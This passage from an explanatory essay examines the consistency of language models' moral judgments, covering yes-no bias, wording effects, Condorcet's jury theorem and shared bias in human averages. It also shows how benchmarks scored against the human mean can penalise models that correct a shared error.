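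In another of the studies, people and models read about everyday conflicts from Reddit and judged either whether the writer would be wrong to do something or whether they would be wrong not to do it. According to the technology news site 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. Cheung told the site that people don't show this bias. People may still have a small bias, though a gap of 4.6 points could also be due to chance.

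By the standard of consistency, these models would have improved by becoming more like the average person. The training that turns a model into a chatbot may have caused their biases. Cheung and colleagues found strong biases in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version before that training or in one trained on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from one family of models. Maier, one of the researchers, concludes that developers can't rely on people's ratings of a model's replies to detect such biases.

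Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that this sensitivity undermines earlier conclusions about how well models' moral judgments match people's.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer models on twenty dilemmas, asking separately whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the same course 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no", though some of its answers were unusable. Most of this gap came from a bias toward the word "no" (70 points), and the rest from a bias toward the option printed last. When the model reasoned first,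 the gap shrank by 70 points.

GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost free of the bias, with a gap of 8 points. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order, the model leaned by 42 points toward whichever answer affirmed the question, so it tended both to approve of a course of action and to oppose it, depending on how the question was worded. Ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 were much steadier, typically varying by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms. This is reassuring for studies that use ratings.

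### When doing nothing is the consistent answer

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested the preference for inaction with pairs of questions like these. A driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive and suffering in the first version but dead in the second.

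Across 218 such pairs, the eight models in the main test answered "no" to both questions between 6% of the time (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 55% of the time (Gemma 3 12B). Gemini 2.0 Flash was also inconsistent in another 23% of pairs, where it answered "yes" to both questions, which also reverses the outcome. Lee and colleagues had chosen scenarios on which models playing different moral philosophers disagreed. This raised the rates, which averaged about 30% across the eight models on the chosen scenarios but about 17% on a random sample from the full pool. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people do better.

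Two "no" answers also aren't always a contradiction. Someone may believe that we are more responsible for what we do than for what we allow, or that the driver shouldn't interfere with the friend either way. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better. But approving of a course of action and also opposing it is inconsistent on almost any moral view.

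Majority votes on such a pair of questions can lead to opposite outcomes. Suppose that 60% of people say "no" to both questions about the deer, 25% consistently want it killed and 15% consistently want it left alive. Then 75% vote against having the friend kill it, and 85% vote against stopping the friend. The deer lives or dies depending on how the question is worded, and asking a thousand more people would only make each result more certain.

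### When a larger majority is more surely wrong

People who believe that moral questions have right answers can use those answers as the standard. Others may prefer an idealised judgment, which is what people would think if they knew the facts and had reflected carefully. Shared bias is the gap between the chosen standard and what people now think on average. Nobody can observe either standard directly, so the case for trusting the average has to rest on an argument about how groups come to be right.

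The best-known argument of this kind is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number of people, *n*, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each person has the same probability *p* of voting for the right answer, and their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

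As the group grows, this probability rises toward 1 if *p* is above one half and falls toward 0 if *p* is below one half. The table gives calculated values.

| Chance that one person is right | 11 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |

When people share a small tendency to be wrong, the majority of a large group is much more likely to be wrong than any one member is. This is the reverse of what happens when they share a small tendency to be right. For example, if each person has a 45% chance of being right, one person chosen at random is a much better guide than the majority of a thousand.

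Being right more often than not on average isn't enough either. Suppose people have a 70% chance of being right on four fifths of questions and only a 40% chance on the rest, because those questions are misleading. A typical person is right 64% of the time overall, while a majority of 1,001 people is right about 80% of the time, because it gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong. The theorem's conclusion that a large majority is almost certain to be right fails here because votes are not independent across the whole set of questions. If one person gets a question wrong, it is more likely to be a misleading one, so the next person is more likely to get it wrong too.

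The same thing happens with ratings. Suppose people's ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, centred one point above the right answer. One person's rating has a 17% chance of being within half a point of that answer. The chance rises to 24% for the average of four people, but falls below 1% for the average of a hundred.

### Averages of people and models on news headlines

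The experiment by Abels and Lenaerts shows these patterns in a task with known answers. Some headlines were real. In the others, the researchers had swapped the group, for example by changing "men" to "women" in a headline that said men felt better off than last year. People and models judged how likely each headline was to be real. The table gives the share of headlines that people judged correctly, both individually and when the answers of eight people were averaged.

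| Headlines about | One person | Average of eight people |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, altered | 65% | 79% |
| Age, genuine | 65% | 75% |
| Gender, altered | 57% | 67% |
| Gender, genuine | 53% | 55% |
| Ethnicity, genuine | 48% | 48% |
| Age, altered | 44% | 43% |

Averaging helped most where individuals were already right well over half the time. Where they were right less than half the time, it made no difference or did slight harm. The researchers attribute this to shared habits of belief. People tended to accept headlines about age and doubt headlines about ethnicity, whatever the headlines said. As a result, they were right about genuine headlines on age and altered ones on ethnicity, but wrong about altered headlines on age and genuine ones on ethnicity.

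Averaging helped models less than it helped people, because the models tended to fail on the same headlines. Pairs of models averaged 0.86 on a measure of how often two respondents are right and wrong together, while pairs of people averaged 0.39. On this measure, 0 means no relation and 1 means the strongest possible relation.

Averaging also did not remove a racial bias. Both people and models rated good news about white people as more believable than good news about African Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap for genuine headlines was 0.17 for the average person and still 0.17 after averaging eight people. For models, it was 0.24 before and after averaging.

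Abels and Lenaerts conclude that simple averaging can make models' biases worse, but their figures support only the narrower claim that averaging removes noise that hides a bias. On altered headlines about gender, 16 of the 18 models rated good news about women as more believable, though the difference was statistically significant for only a minority of the models. The average of the models did show a significant bias, but its size, 0.11, was the same as the average size in the individual models, so averaging had not increased the bias.

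Turning the average into a yes-or-no verdict can magnify the effect of a bias, though. If a group leans slightly toward the wrong answer, an erratic member will often be right by luck, but the group's verdict hardly ever will be.

In mixed groups of people and stronger models, learning separate weights for each topic raised accuracy from 0.678 to 0.813 and cut the ethnic gap on genuine headlines from 0.23 to 0.04. But the method learned its weights from headlines that the researchers knew to be real or altered, and there is no such training set for moral questions.

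### Whether the average is evidence about morality

Some people regard average moral judgment as evidence about what is right. For example, a moral theory that permitted torturing someone for fun would seem mistaken partly because almost everyone condemns such torture. If people have some ability to tell right from wrong, along with private quirks, then averaging their judgments should remove the effects of the quirks and keep those of the ability. Averaging also removes the effects of moods and misreadings, which nobody defends as moral insight.

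Others reply that the average is evidence only about opinion. Condorcet's theorem doesn't refute this view, because it assumes that people are right more often than not. To check that assumption for moral questions, we would need to know the right answers, and we can't take them from the average without assuming what we are trying to check. The theorem also assumes that people's errors are independent, which is doubtful. People who grew up with the same laws, religion and television are likely to share mistakes, and a survey of free citizens in a slaveholding society might have found confident approval of slavery.

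This reply shows that agreement can mislead, but not that it is worthless. Agreement is better evidence among people with different upbringings and interests, because they share fewer sources of error. That is a reason to compare populations even if no population's average is right.

A more radical objection is that shared bias, *m* − *s*, has no meaning without an outside standard *s*. Someone who thinks moral judgments express attitudes may see nothing that the average attitude could be wrong about. This seems correct for table manners, where the rule is whatever people generally accept. The objection is harder to maintain when a group's answer reverses with the wording, because the group then has no single attitude for the average to measure.

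Idealised judgment offers one way to define *s* without assuming moral facts. Researchers could show people both wordings of a question, point out any conflict between their answers and let them revise. The average shift would be only an estimate of the shared bias, because people might revise for bad reasons, such as wanting to please the researcher, and further reflection might change their answers again.

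Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. Such tests can't help decide between these views of the average, because a model would get the same score whichever view is correct.

### The penalty for correcting a shared error

Suppose there is a right answer, and it lies δ points from the population mean *m*. A model that corrects a fraction *c* of this error answers *m* + *c*δ. Its squared error is *c*²δ² on a test that scores it against the mean, and (1 − *c*)²δ² against the right answer. Correcting the whole error therefore raises the model's squared error on the test by δ² and lowers its squared error against the right answer by the same amount.

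On a hypothetical test, the mean is off by two points on a fifth of the items and correct on the rest. The personal variance is 4, and each of three models also has its own unrelated squared error of 0.5. The table gives the calculated results.

| | MSE against the mean | Rater equivalence | MSE against the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that repeats the shared error | 0.5 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
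| Model that corrects half of it | 0.7 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Model that corrects all of it | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

The test puts the three models in the reverse of their true order. A percentile rank would hide this, because if people all have the same spread, even the model with an MSE of 1.3 beats over 99.9% of them on fifty items. The penalty shows up only when researchers compare models with one another, or when developers use the score to decide which model to release.

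Inconsistent answer keys cause the same problem. If people's answers average 3 with one wording and 5 with an equivalent one, a model that answers 4 both times has a squared error of 1 on each item. A model that copies the effect of the wording gets a perfect score.

Penalizing departures from the mean is still reasonable, because most large ones are probably not moral progress. For example, GPT-4.5 misjudged the norm when it rated waving to a friend in one's own room almost five points too low. A test scored against the mean doesn't distinguish corrections from mistakes, but treating every departure as an error will be right more often than not. It will be wrong on items where people share a bias, and researchers can exempt those items only if they identify them by some standard other than the average rating.
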